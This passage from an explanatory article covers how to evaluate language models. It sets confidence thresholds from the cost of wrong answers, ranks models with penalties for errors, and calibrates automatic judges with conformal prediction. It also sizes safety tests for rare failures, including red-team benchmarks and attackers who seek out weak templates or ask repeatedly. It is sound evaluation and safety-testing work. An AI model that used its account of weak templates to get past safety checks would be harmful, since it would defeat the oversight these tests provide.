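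But both test categories are common on Arena, so the result doesn't show that 250 hospital prompts would be enough. Jung and colleagues also point out that votes are a weak guide to trust, because people can prefer a helpful-sounding answer that is false or unsafe. Frick and colleagues note that their approach can learn from other kinds of feedback. A hospital could use clinicians' judgements of which answers contain dangerous errors, but someone would first have to collect enough of those judgements.

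## Setting a threshold from the cost of errors

Weights help a buyer choose between models, but whether a model should answer a question or admit that it doesn't know depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one costs $c$ points, and an abstention scores 0. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving it earns an average of $p - c(1-p)$ points. This is more than zero only when

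$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}.$$

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, $t$. Rearranging the formula gives the penalty that a threshold implies, $c = t/(1-t)$.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Confidence threshold |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |

A hospital that wants 95% confidence is treating one wrong answer as cancelling out 19 right ones. Near the top of the scale, small changes in the threshold imply large changes in the penalty for a wrong answer. Going from 95% to 99% makes that penalty more than five times as large.

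### Earlier versions in engineering and medicine

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a rule of this kind for machines that recognise patterns, such as printed characters. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) cites his 1970 paper as a classic source for penalising errors to control abstention. Chow's machine can reject a character and leave it for a person to read. It should do so when the probability of an error exceeds the penalty for a rejection divided by the penalty for an error, with both penalties measured against a correct reading. With the scores above, an abstention is 1 point worse than a right answer and an error is $1 + c$ points worse, so the machine should reject when $1 - p > 1/(1+c)$, which is the same rule.

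The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a medical version in 1975. Let $B$ be the benefit of treating a patient who has a disease and $H$ the harm of treating one who doesn't. A doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds $H/(B+H)$. If $B = 1$ and $H = c$, the threshold is again $c/(1+c)$.

Doctors often have a low threshold for treatment. If treatment helps the sick nine times as much as it harms the healthy, a doctor should treat whenever the probability of disease is above 10%. High-stakes decisions therefore don't always require high confidence, because failing to act can do more harm than acting unnecessarily.

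### Two models that change places

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A answers all of them and gets 85 right and 15 wrong. Model B gets 66 right and 4 wrong, and abstains on 30. Their scores are $85 - 15c$ and $66 - 4c$.

| Penalty | Threshold | Model A | Model B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 85 | 66 | A |
| 1 | 50% | 70 | 62 | A |
| 1.73 | 63% | 59 | 59 | A or B |
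| 3 | 75% | 40 | 54 | B |
| 9 | 90% | -50 | 30 | B |
| 19 | 95% | -200 | -10 | Always abstain |

A and B tie at a threshold of 63% because A gives 30 more answers than B, and 19 of those 30 (63%) are right. The extra answers are worth having only when the threshold is below 63%.

At a penalty of 19, B still ranks higher than A, but a system that always abstains would beat both. A model beats constant abstention only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds $t$, which is 95% at this penalty. That share is 85% for A and 94% for B. The penalty therefore also sets a minimum standard for accepting a model at all. Here, no more than 5% of its answers can be wrong. Proving that a model meets this standard from a limited number of questions is a separate statistical problem.

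### Whether models adjust to a stated penalty

A model can follow the rule only if it changes how often it answers when the penalty changes. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, tested this in March 2025 with four main combinations of reward and penalty:

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | -8 | 89% |
| +1 | -4 | 80% |
| +4 | -1 | 20% |
| +8 | -1 | 11% |

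The questions had four options, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time, and a rational model should answer every question in the last two cases. The questions came from MedQA, a set of medical licensing questions, and from MMLU and GPQA. The six models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller model from each family.

Wu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting and wrote each in three wordings, so that one lucky phrasing couldn't decide the result. These are the average scores at the penalty of 8, where 1 means every answer was right and 0 is the score for refusing every question:

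| Prompting method | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty not mentioned | -0.62 | -0.41 | -3.66 |
| Penalty stated | -0.57 | -0.36 | -3.47 |
| Penalty stated, with steps to follow | -0.60 | -0.39 | -3.43 |
| A separate prompt for each step | -0.16 | 0.01 | -1.31 |

Stating the penalty hardly helped. Using separate prompts to answer, estimate confidence and weigh the payoffs helped much more, but even then the average model only matched the score for refusing every question on MMLU and fell below it on the other two tests.

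The models could do the arithmetic. When Wu and colleagues offered them a gamble that could only lose points, with no question attached, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time across 100 wordings. When Wu and colleagues attached the same payoffs to GPQA questions, so that refusing was always best, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. They seem to have had trouble combining the arithmetic with a hard question.

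The prompting method also changed the ranking. On GPQA with a penalty of 8, switching from a prompt that didn't mention the penalty to separate prompts moved Gemini 1.5 Pro from second to fifth and GPT-4o mini from fifth to third. Five of the 15 model pairs reversed order, giving a Kendall's tau of 0.33.

With separate prompts, GPT-4o scored -0.05 on GPQA at a penalty of 8 but -1.12 at a penalty of 4. It did better under the harsher penalty probably because it often reported a confidence between 80% and 89%, which is high enough to answer at a penalty of 4 but not at 8. Its actual accuracy on these questions was only about 52%, so it should have refused most of them at both penalties.

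Separate prompts lowered scores when the penalty for a wrong answer was small, because the models refused some questions on which even a random guess would gain points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend not offering a refusal option in such cases. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed separate prompts on GPQA, and scored below zero even with them. All of these models are now old.

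### Putting the threshold in the test instructions

Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, so a model can only gain by guessing. In September 2025, OpenAI researchers proposed a change in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Evaluators would add an instruction to each question to answer only above a stated confidence, and would give the matching penalty for errors. (The paper pairs a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

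The researchers acknowledge that a penalty should ideally reflect real harm, which varies with the problem, the application and the users. Developers would never agree on one hidden penalty for everyone. Stating the penalty makes the grading clear even if the number is arbitrary. It also means one model can be the best at every threshold by changing how often it answers. If the penalty is hidden, a model's rank depends partly on whether its usual rate of answering happens to suit that penalty.

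Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One comparison resembles the invented example above. Without a stated penalty, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, while GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong and abstained on the rest. o4-mini leads on accuracy, but any penalty above about 0.08 per wrong answer puts GPT-5-mini ahead. When the prompt told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini led on accuracy, 21.8% to 20.2%, so o4-mini's original lead evidently came from guessing more often.

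They also ran four larger models. The middle column below applies a penalty of 1 to answers that the models gave without knowing about it:

| Model | Accuracy, no penalty stated | Hidden penalty of 1 | Stated penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Claude rises from last to second under the hidden penalty because it was already abstaining more than the other models. It returns to last when the prompt states the penalty and the other models can adjust. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and didn't design this as a controlled comparison of models, so the exact order matters less than how it changed when the prompt stated the penalty.

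The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero.

Other tests found almost no adjustment. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) tested 11 frontier models on mathematical, medical and scientific questions with penalties for wrong answers from 1 to 100, and the models almost never abstained at any level. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also found that models kept answering as penalties rose, even when the prompt told them to use their confidence to decide whether to answer.

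Kalai and colleagues may have had better results partly because SimpleQA's questions are about obscure facts, which a model either knows or doesn't. They also offered partial credit for abstaining instead of a penalty for errors. The two are mathematically equivalent, so credit of 0.75 for abstaining and 0 for an error still gives a threshold of 75%, but models may not treat them alike. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews this research and reports that in *I-CALM* (2026), a study of prompts with announced payoffs, models responded far more to the reward for abstaining than to the penalty. However, Kalai and colleagues found similar performance in a small check with penalties.

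The same review describes several studies in which the way the prompt offered abstention mattered more than the stakes. In one, adding an "Unknown" option to true-or-false questions made models abstain more. A model that abstains more after such a change isn't necessarily following the threshold, so an evaluator should keep the wording fixed, vary only the threshold, and check that the abstention rate changes accordingly.

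Training a model on stated thresholds doesn't guarantee that it will follow them. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gave a model a random threshold with each training question and based the reward on that threshold. The model hallucinated less often, but its refusal rate hardly depended on the threshold in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that models trained with its method, RLEC, do adapt their decisions to the stated target.

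Ordinary users rarely state a threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Without one, even a model that follows a stated 75% threshold perfectly may answer a question about drug doses with no more caution than one about film trivia. A company that knows what errors cost it can put the threshold in the system prompt, but it then has to test the model with that prompt.

### Rankings that penalise wrong answers

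One public ranking, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), already penalises errors. It tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult factual questions about business, health, law and other fields. Its index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1 and a threshold of 50%. The prompt told models to answer only if confident but did not specify the penalty.

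Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8 points, although it got 36% of the questions right, compared with 39% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5. Only three models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth.

Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took first place with 13 points. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, it was 14 points more accurate than Grok 4 but still had a high hallucination rate, meaning the share of questions it failed to get right that it answered wrongly. The published figures are enough to work out how these models would score under other penalties:

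| Model | Right | Wrong | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 40% | 13 | -67 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 5 | -58 |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 0 | -78 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | -6 | -50 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | -10 | -109 |

At a penalty of 3, Claude 4.5 Haiku would score highest of the five models despite having the fewest right answers, but abstaining on every question would score higher still. These scores assume that the models would give the same answers if they knew about the larger penalty.

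The leading models have since improved a lot. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, Claude Fable 5.2 leads on both accuracy (79%) and the penalised score (67), which means it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. With a penalty of 9 per wrong answer, it would score about -29, so even the leader isn't reliable enough for a 90% threshold on questions this hard unless it abstains more.

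The order by hallucination rate is quite different. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, comes third with 8%. A model that knows little can still achieve a low rate by abstaining on nearly every question it can't answer, so the rate alone is a poor guide. But it matters more as the penalty rises. At a penalty of 9, Gemini 4 Carbon would overtake Claude Fable 5.2 if it got at least 15% of the questions right.

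Two models with the same accuracy can also have very different error rates. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of knowledge about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave answers that matched the right entity 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of questions and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama abstained more. Llama therefore ranks higher under any penalty for hallucinations.

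Combining accuracy and hallucination rate in one index can lower a model's score when it gets another question right. Version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's general Intelligence Index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the non-hallucination rate, according to Sebastian Raschka. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and abstains on 9. It earns 7.90 + 2.14, or 10.04 points. If it replaces one abstention with a right answer, the total falls to 8.00 + 2.00, or 10.00, because the same 12 errors are now a larger share of the questions it didn't get right. A direct penalty for each wrong answer never has this effect.

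### When some errors are worse than others

A single penalty assumes that all wrong answers are equally bad. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing a lift's maximum load is much worse than inventing the meaning of an acronym. If an answer can be wrong in several ways, with probabilities $q_k$ and costs $c_k$, the model should give it only when

$$p > \sum_k q_k c_k.$$

Suppose a correct dose has a gain of 1, a slightly low dose has a loss of 1, and a dangerous overdose has a loss of 50. If a suggested dose has a 90% chance of being correct, an 8% chance of being slightly low, and a 2% chance of being a dangerous overdose, the expected loss is 0.08 + 1.00, or 1.08. This is more than the expected gain of 0.90, so the model should abstain. A suggestion with only a 70% chance of being correct may still be worth giving if every possible error has a loss of 1, because the expected gain of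 0.70 is more than the expected loss of 0.30. Clinicians' severity grades can sort errors into kinds, but someone still has to decide how many mild errors are as bad as one severe error.

Abstaining can also do harm, as the NOHARM benchmark showed for medical advice. If abstaining has a penalty of $a$, the threshold becomes $(c-a)/(1+c)$. When a wrong answer has a penalty of 4 and abstaining has none, the model needs to be 80% confident to answer. If abstaining has a penalty of 2, because the patient is far from any doctor, the threshold drops to 40%.

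### Adding human review

An organisation can also pay someone to check the answer. Suppose a check costs $r$, and the reviewer catches every wrong answer and approves every right one. A checked answer is worth $p - r$ on average, and an unchecked one is worth $p - c(1-p)$. This gives two thresholds:

- **Below $r$:** discard the answer, because it is too unlikely to be worth checking.
- **Between $r$ and $1 - r/c$:** have someone check it.
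- **Above $1 - r/c$:** use it without a check.

In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer gave doctors a similar pair of thresholds, with a diagnostic test as the middle option between withholding treatment and giving it.

If an error costs 19 and a check costs 0.2, reviewers should see answers with a confidence between 20% and 98.9%. If reviewers overlook one wrong answer in five, the lower threshold rises from 20% to 83%, because enough errors get through to cancel the gain from the right answers. The upper threshold barely changes. A hospital that wrongly assumes its reviewers catch every error will send them many answers that it should discard, so it needs to measure how many errors they catch.

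### Creative work

When a novelist asks for an invented drug, the penalty for a false statement is about zero, so the threshold is also about zero and the model should always answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that training should stop models from stating confident falsehoods, but it makes the same exception for fiction. Offering the model a way to refuse would probably do more harm than good here, as it did in Wu and colleagues' tests when the penalty for errors was low.

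Other kinds of error still cause losses, and each needs its own threshold. Suppose a publisher gains 1 from an original passage and loses 99 if the passage copies someone else's work. It should print the passage only if it is at least 99% sure that the text isn't copied. Here $p$ is the probability that the passage is original, not that it is true. A similar calculation applies to private details about a real person.

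Different parts of a book can also have different penalties for errors. Suppose the publisher of the cholera novel described earlier thinks one false date in the historical note is as bad as three true ones are good. The model should then leave out or look up any date it is less than 75% sure of.

### When stated confidence is unreliable

The rule requires the true probability that an answer is right, but a model can only estimate it. Its confidence is well calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Many models are overconfident. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research in which models reported an average confidence of 94%, regardless of the quality of their explanations.

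An evaluator can correct for this by testing which level of stated confidence works best. Suppose model A from the example reports these levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 49 | 98% |
| 95% | 30 | 24 | 80% |
| 90% | 20 | 12 | 60% |

With a penalty of 9, the threshold is 90%. Taking the stated confidence at face value would accept all 100 answers, for a score of -50. Keeping only answers with a stated confidence of at least 95% gives 73 right and 7 wrong, for a score of 10. Keeping only those at 99% gives 49 right and 1 wrong, for a score of 40.

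That is better than model B's 30, so the ranking reverses again. A penalised ranking partly measures how well each model decides when to abstain. A company that sets its own cut-off for abstaining may do better with a lower-ranked model that reports more useful confidence. For a fair comparison, the company would also need to fit a cut-off for B.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) uses this approach for its baseline methods. It tries every cut-off from 0.01 to 0.99 on a separate set of questions and picks the one that best balances needless abstentions against wrong answers. The confidence score can come from asking the model how confident it is or from the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. A company should use its own penalty when choosing the cut-off, and refit it if the questions or the prompt change.

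No cut-off will help if the model reports 95% for everything, but asking for its confidence in a better way sometimes will. Wu and colleagues found that models gave better-calibrated estimates when the prompt showed them only the letter of their answer, without their reasoning. The final score improved in 10 of 12 cases, perhaps because a persuasive argument makes a wrong answer look more certain.

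*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* also applied the rule to models' stated confidence after they had answered, and *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports that this raised their scores. Raising the penalty had little effect on the models' accuracy or stated confidence. If that holds for the model being tested, an evaluator can collect answers and confidence levels once and use them to compare many penalties.

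### When the cost is uncertain

Few organisations can say that the penalty for a wrong answer is exactly 3 points, but a rough range may be enough to choose a model. In the two-model example, A's lead over B is $19 - 11c$, which is positive only when the penalty $c$ is below about 1.73. If a hospital is sure that its penalty is between 3 and 10, B is the better choice throughout that range. The hospital still needs a more precise estimate to set the threshold.

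If the range is 1 to 3, either model could be better. Choosing B would lose 8 points if the true penalty is 1, while choosing A would lose 14 if it is 3. B is the safer choice unless the hospital has reason to think the lower figure is much more likely.

To set one threshold for an uncertain penalty, the hospital should average the possible penalties, not the thresholds. Suppose the penalty is equally likely to be 1 or 19. The average penalty is 10, which gives a threshold of 91%. Averaging the two thresholds, 50% and 95%, would give 72.5%, which is far too low because it corresponds to a penalty of only 2.6. If the penalty varies because some patients are at much greater risk, and the hospital can identify them, separate thresholds for the two groups will work better than a single threshold.

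## Testing whether a model meets a threshold

After an organisation sets an acceptance threshold, for example based on the consequences of errors, it has to test whether a model meets it. People can rarely read every test answer, so an automatic scorer usually marks most of them. The scorer needs its own cutoff between acceptable and unacceptable answers. A faithfulness score of 0.8 means little until people have labelled answers from the intended use and compared their labels with the scores.

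### Finding a cutoff for the scorer

Sarmah, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric*, set out an early method based on risk management in finance:

1. Identify what could go wrong in the intended use and how much error the people responsible will tolerate.
2. Collect questions and answers like those the model will handle, and have people label the answers, for example as hallucinated or not.
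3. Score the answers automatically and fit a cutoff on part of the data.
4. Check the cutoff on the rest, and repeat with different splits (cross-validation).

The method was tested on HaluBench, a public set of questions, source passages and answers with human labels. Removing very short answers and those that a scorer couldn't process left 7,703 entries. The scorers included two software libraries, UpTrain and RAGAS, which break an answer into claims and check each against the source. Both used GPT-4o mini for this.

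These results come from one fitting method, which can label an answer "hallucinated", "not hallucinated", or both if the score is inconclusive. The target is how often its output must include the correct label.

| Target | UpTrain cutoff | UpTrain answers with one label | RAGAS cutoff | RAGAS answers with one label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.54 | 85% | 0.40 | 76% |
| 90% | 0.451 | 37% | 0.0755 | 38% |
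| 99% | 0.26 | 32% | 0 | 0% |

At the 90% target, an answer that scores 0.3 is above the RAGAS cutoff but below the UpTrain one, so a cutoff fitted to one library can't be used for the other. At the 99% target, every answer scored by RAGAS gets both labels, which guarantees that the correct label is included but no longer separates good answers from bad.

A 95% target does not ensure that at most 5% of answers are hallucinated, although Sarmah and colleagues suggest that target for a company willing to accept 5% hallucinations. The target is for how often the assigned labels include the correct one, so an answer with both labels counts as a success. With UpTrain and an 80% target, the correct label is missing for 19% of answers. All of these are among the 85% with a single label, so about 22% of the single labels are wrong. A company that wants to limit hallucinations should instead measure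 the share of answers above the cutoff that people labelled as hallucinated.

The test also needs enough labels from the intended use. In the MedVAL study, Aali and colleagues had physicians grade between 85 and 190 medical texts for each of six tasks. If a scorer agrees with physicians on 90% of 85 texts, the standard error is 3.3 percentage points. The estimated share of dangerous texts it catches is even less certain, because that estimate is based only on the dangerous texts.

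### Conformal prediction

The fitting method in the table uses conformal prediction, a way of choosing a cutoff that comes with a guarantee. For example, a hospital might want a model's list of possible diagnoses to include the right one at least 90% of the time.

1. Take 99 past cases with known diagnoses.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right diagnosis. A high number means the model did badly.
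3. Sort the 99 numbers and use the 90th smallest as the cutoff.
4. For a new case, list every diagnosis whose number is no higher than the cutoff.

If the new case comes from the same source as the old ones, the number for its right diagnosis is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the sorted list. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the list of possible diagnoses includes the right one. This works even for a poor model, but its lists of diagnoses are longer.

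The guarantee depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping old and new cases would not change the probability of seeing them. Suppose the 99 cases were common illnesses and the cutoff came out at 0.7. If the hospital then uses the model for rare diseases, the right diagnosis may often get a probability of only 10%. Its number is then 0.9, which is above the cutoff, so it is left off the list. The hospital cannot tell from the calculation that this has happened.

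In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the problem in 16 older open models. They calibrated on one of 17 MMLU subjects and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs. Every model fell well below the 90% target on some pairs, and several did on more than half.

Their remedy gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It needs questions from the new use, but not their answers. It improved coverage for every model but made the lists somewhat longer. It relies on the model making similar errors on similar-looking questions, which is hard to check without those answers.

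### Limiting the error rate

A hospital may prefer a single answer or an abstention to a list. Researchers have adapted the conformal approach to limit the error rate among the questions a model chooses to answer. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested this on school science questions with a 10% error limit. The method picks the loosest confidence cutoff that keeps an upper bound on the error rate within the limit. Qwen3-4B was wrong on 12.6% of questions when it answered them all. With the cutoff, it answered 85% of them and was wrong on 7.0% of those.

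Salem and colleagues then kept the cutoff and changed the prompt template:

| Template | Errors, original cutoff | Errors, refitted cutoff | Questions answered, original cutoff | Questions answered, refitted cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 7.3% | 7.3% | 87% | 87% |
| Formal wording | 7.8% | 7.8% | 90% | 90% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 20.3% | 6.7% | 67% | 36% |

Formal wording made little difference to the error rate, but the reasoning template raised it to twice the permitted level. Refitting the cutoff on answers from that template brought the error rate back within the limit, but the model then answered barely a third of the questions.

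A change in the mix of questions can also push errors above the limit. When Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions and then made half the test questions hard, Qwen3-4B's error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials. Using separate cutoffs for each level of difficulty reduced that share to zero. A hospital could fit separate cutoffs for emergency and routine cases if it has enough labelled cases of each. With fewer than 50 labelled questions from a new subject, the method couldn't validate any cutoff based on that subject alone.

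Other recent methods apply the principle to longer text and to LLM judges. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes methods that split an answer into claims and delete the doubtful ones, but proposes changing how the model samples answers instead. Deleting claims limits false statements, but in medicine it could also remove a necessary warning. *Taming Variability* (2025) uses one calibrated score to decide whether to release an answer, abstain, try again or escalate. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) accepts a judge's verdict only when its uncertainty is below a cutoff fitted to human labels. Otherwise the judge gets web search results, and a person reviews any case that remains uncertain.

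### How many trials a rare failure needs

With a reliable way to recognise failures, the evaluator can test the model itself. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

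Showing that a rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and applies it to safety benchmarks. A perfect result on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, shows only that the rate is below 0.57%. A model with a true rate of 0.1% would get a perfect result 59% of the time.

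Three thousand trials are enough to approve a model, but a good model may still fail the test. If its true rate is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 trials without a failure. A larger test can allow some failures and still keep the chance of approving a model at the limit to 5%:

| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing, true rate 0.05% | Chance of passing, true rate 0.01% |
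|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 44% | over 99% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 79% | over 99% |

Ranking models takes even more data than testing one against a threshold. Kaur calculates that it takes about 3,700 prompts per model to detect the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5% with 80% power. Showing that the better model's failure rate is below 1%, with about the same power, takes about 2,000 prompts.

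Before seeing any results, the evaluator has to fix the number of trials and the number of failures allowed. Someone who adds more questions after every disappointing result will eventually approve some models that are over the limit. *READY or Not* (2026), on approving AI agents for business use, likewise requires the definition of loss, the tolerance and the confidence level to be fixed in advance. If there is too little data for a precise bound, the evaluator should report "insufficient evidence" and leave the limit unchanged.

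### What counts as a separate trial

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but benchmark prompts often come in families that share a template. If the average family has $m$ prompts and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family, the effective number of trials is roughly

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

If prompts come in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, 3,000 prompts provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. A test with no failures then shows a failure rate below roughly 0.34% instead of 0.1%. Because this formula is only an approximation, Kaur recommends using a statistical model of the dependence to calculate the final bound.

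Running each prompt several times raises a similar problem. Kaur's example is the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reported that four of 328 prompts had produced a response worse than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt. These figures give the failure rate per prompt, but the card didn't disclose enough to calculate the rate per response, which is more relevant to users.

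Repeated runs are still useful for finding prompts that fail occasionally. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), the share of unsafe responses from Qwen 2.5 7B was 7.50% with five runs per prompt and 7.54% with 150. But the number of prompts with at least one unsafe response rose from 771 to 1,554, out of about 5,700. Evaluators should therefore add prompts rather than runs to estimate the average rate, and add runs to find requests that an attacker could exploit by asking repeatedly.

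The prompts also have to resemble actual use, because a model that never fails on one kind of request may still fail often on another. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) replayed a random sample of real traffic to predict failure rates for GPT-5.4. The replayed traffic gave more accurate predictions than a set of deliberately difficult prompts in six of nine categories of disallowed content, but overall it was no better than assuming that the previous rates would continue.

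### When a judge counts the failures

An LLM judge misses some failures and wrongly flags some good answers, so the share it flags isn't the failure rate. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, correct for this with a sample of human labels. Let $L$ be the limit on true failures, $d$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of good answers it wrongly flags. A model exactly at the limit will have a flagged share of

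$$L' = f + (d - f)L.$$

If the limit is a 5% failure rate, a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 3% of good answers will flag 7.35% of the answers from a model at the limit.

The evaluator can only estimate $d$ and $f$ from the human labels, so Feng and colleagues lower the limit to allow for the uncertainty. Suppose people label 500 answers, including 25 failures, and the judge marks another 10,000. By their formula, the model passes only if the judge flags less than about 6.0%, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 3.4%. Testing the 500 human labels alone would also require a failure rate below about 3.4%, so in this case the 10,000 extra answers add almost nothing. Most of the uncertainty comes from the judge's false alarm rate. If the judge wrongly flagged only 1% of good answers, the model could pass with a true failure rate of 3.9%. In Feng and colleagues' tests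 on toxic comments, combining several judge prompts caught more failures and raised fewer false alarms than using one.

This correction is impractical for rare failures. With a limit of 0.1%, the same judge would flag 3.09% of answers from a model at the limit and 3.00% from a model that never fails. Telling these rates apart would take more than 100,000 good answers checked by people. Having people check only the answers the judge flags, about 90 in 3,000, takes far less work. This removes the false alarms but not the missed failures. If the judge catches 90% of failures, the evaluator needs about 3,330 trials without a confirmed failure instead of 3,000.

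### Pass rules for several templates

Averaging over many templates makes a comparison between models more reliable, but it can hide a failure that matters for approval. Suppose the limit is a 0.5% failure rate, and a model fails 0.1% of the time under 19 templates and 5% of the time under one. Its average failure rate across the 20 templates is 0.345%, which is within the limit even though the model fails ten times as often as allowed under one template.

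| Rule | Failure rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 20 templates | 0.345% | Pass |
| Worst template | 5% | Fail |
| Weighted by use, bad template gets 1% of requests | 0.149% | Pass |
| Weighted by use, bad template gets 20% of requests | 1.08% | Fail |

One template's rate is ten times the limit, but the average across templates is within it. The usage-weighted rate stays within the limit as long as that template gets less than about 8% of requests.

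A plain average suits a developer who doesn't know how customers will phrase their requests. It amounts to assuming that every template is equally common, so it is a poor basis for approving a particular product.

Weighting by use is appropriate when the organisation knows its traffic and cares about the total number of failures. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies the failure rate by the expected number of requests. At a million requests a month, a failure rate of 0.149% means about 1,490 failures. The weights need updating when traffic changes, and they don't account for attackers, who will use a template that fails often as many times as they like.

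The worst-case rule fits when someone can seek out the weakest template, or when some people always get it. If the weakest template is the Spanish version of a form, Spanish-speaking patients face a 5% failure rate, however few they are.

With this protection, an evaluator would need about 3,000 trials of each of the 20 templates, or 60,000 in total, to be confident of approving a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% under every template. The evaluator could allow up to eight failures per template. Finding a very bad template takes far fewer trials. A template with a 5% failure rate has a 95% chance of producing at least one failure in 60 trials, so 1,200 trials are enough to screen all 20.

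Evaluators also have to repeat the search for the worst prompt for each model. In *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024), the Llama models had the same worst paraphrase in only 2% of cases. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) found more agreement, but models still had the same worst template on only about 43% of datasets. Even a thorough worst-case test covers only the templates the evaluator tried.

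*SHARP* (2026), a study of social harms, averages the results for the worst 5% of prompts, which is a compromise between the average and the worst case. For the 20 templates above, the worst 5% is the single bad template, while the worst 10% would average 2.55%.

If a product always uses one template, only that template has to pass. *Prompt Risk Control* (Zollo, Morrill and colleagues, 2023) proposes choosing it by approving only prompts whose upper bound on risk is below a limit, and then picking the most helpful of them.

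Testing more prompts makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. If 25 prompts are all exactly at the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 72% chance that at least one will pass, assuming the tests are independent. Zollo and colleagues therefore require 95% confidence that all the approved prompts meet the limit. One simple way to achieve this is to test each of the 25 at 99.8% confidence. For a 0.1% limit, each prompt then needs about 6,200 trials without a failure instead of about 3,000. This correction is unnecessary when every template has to pass, because one lucky pass isn't enough to approve the model.

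### A protocol for two uses

The following protocol applies these methods to a hospital's diagnostic assistant and a publisher's fiction-writing assistant. All limits and results are invented for illustration and are not recommendations.

1. **Describe the use.** Doctors give the diagnostic assistant case notes in five formats, such as typed notes and dictation, and it suggests diagnoses. Authors ask the fiction assistant to continue a story (70% of requests), rewrite a passage (25%) or suggest ideas (5%).

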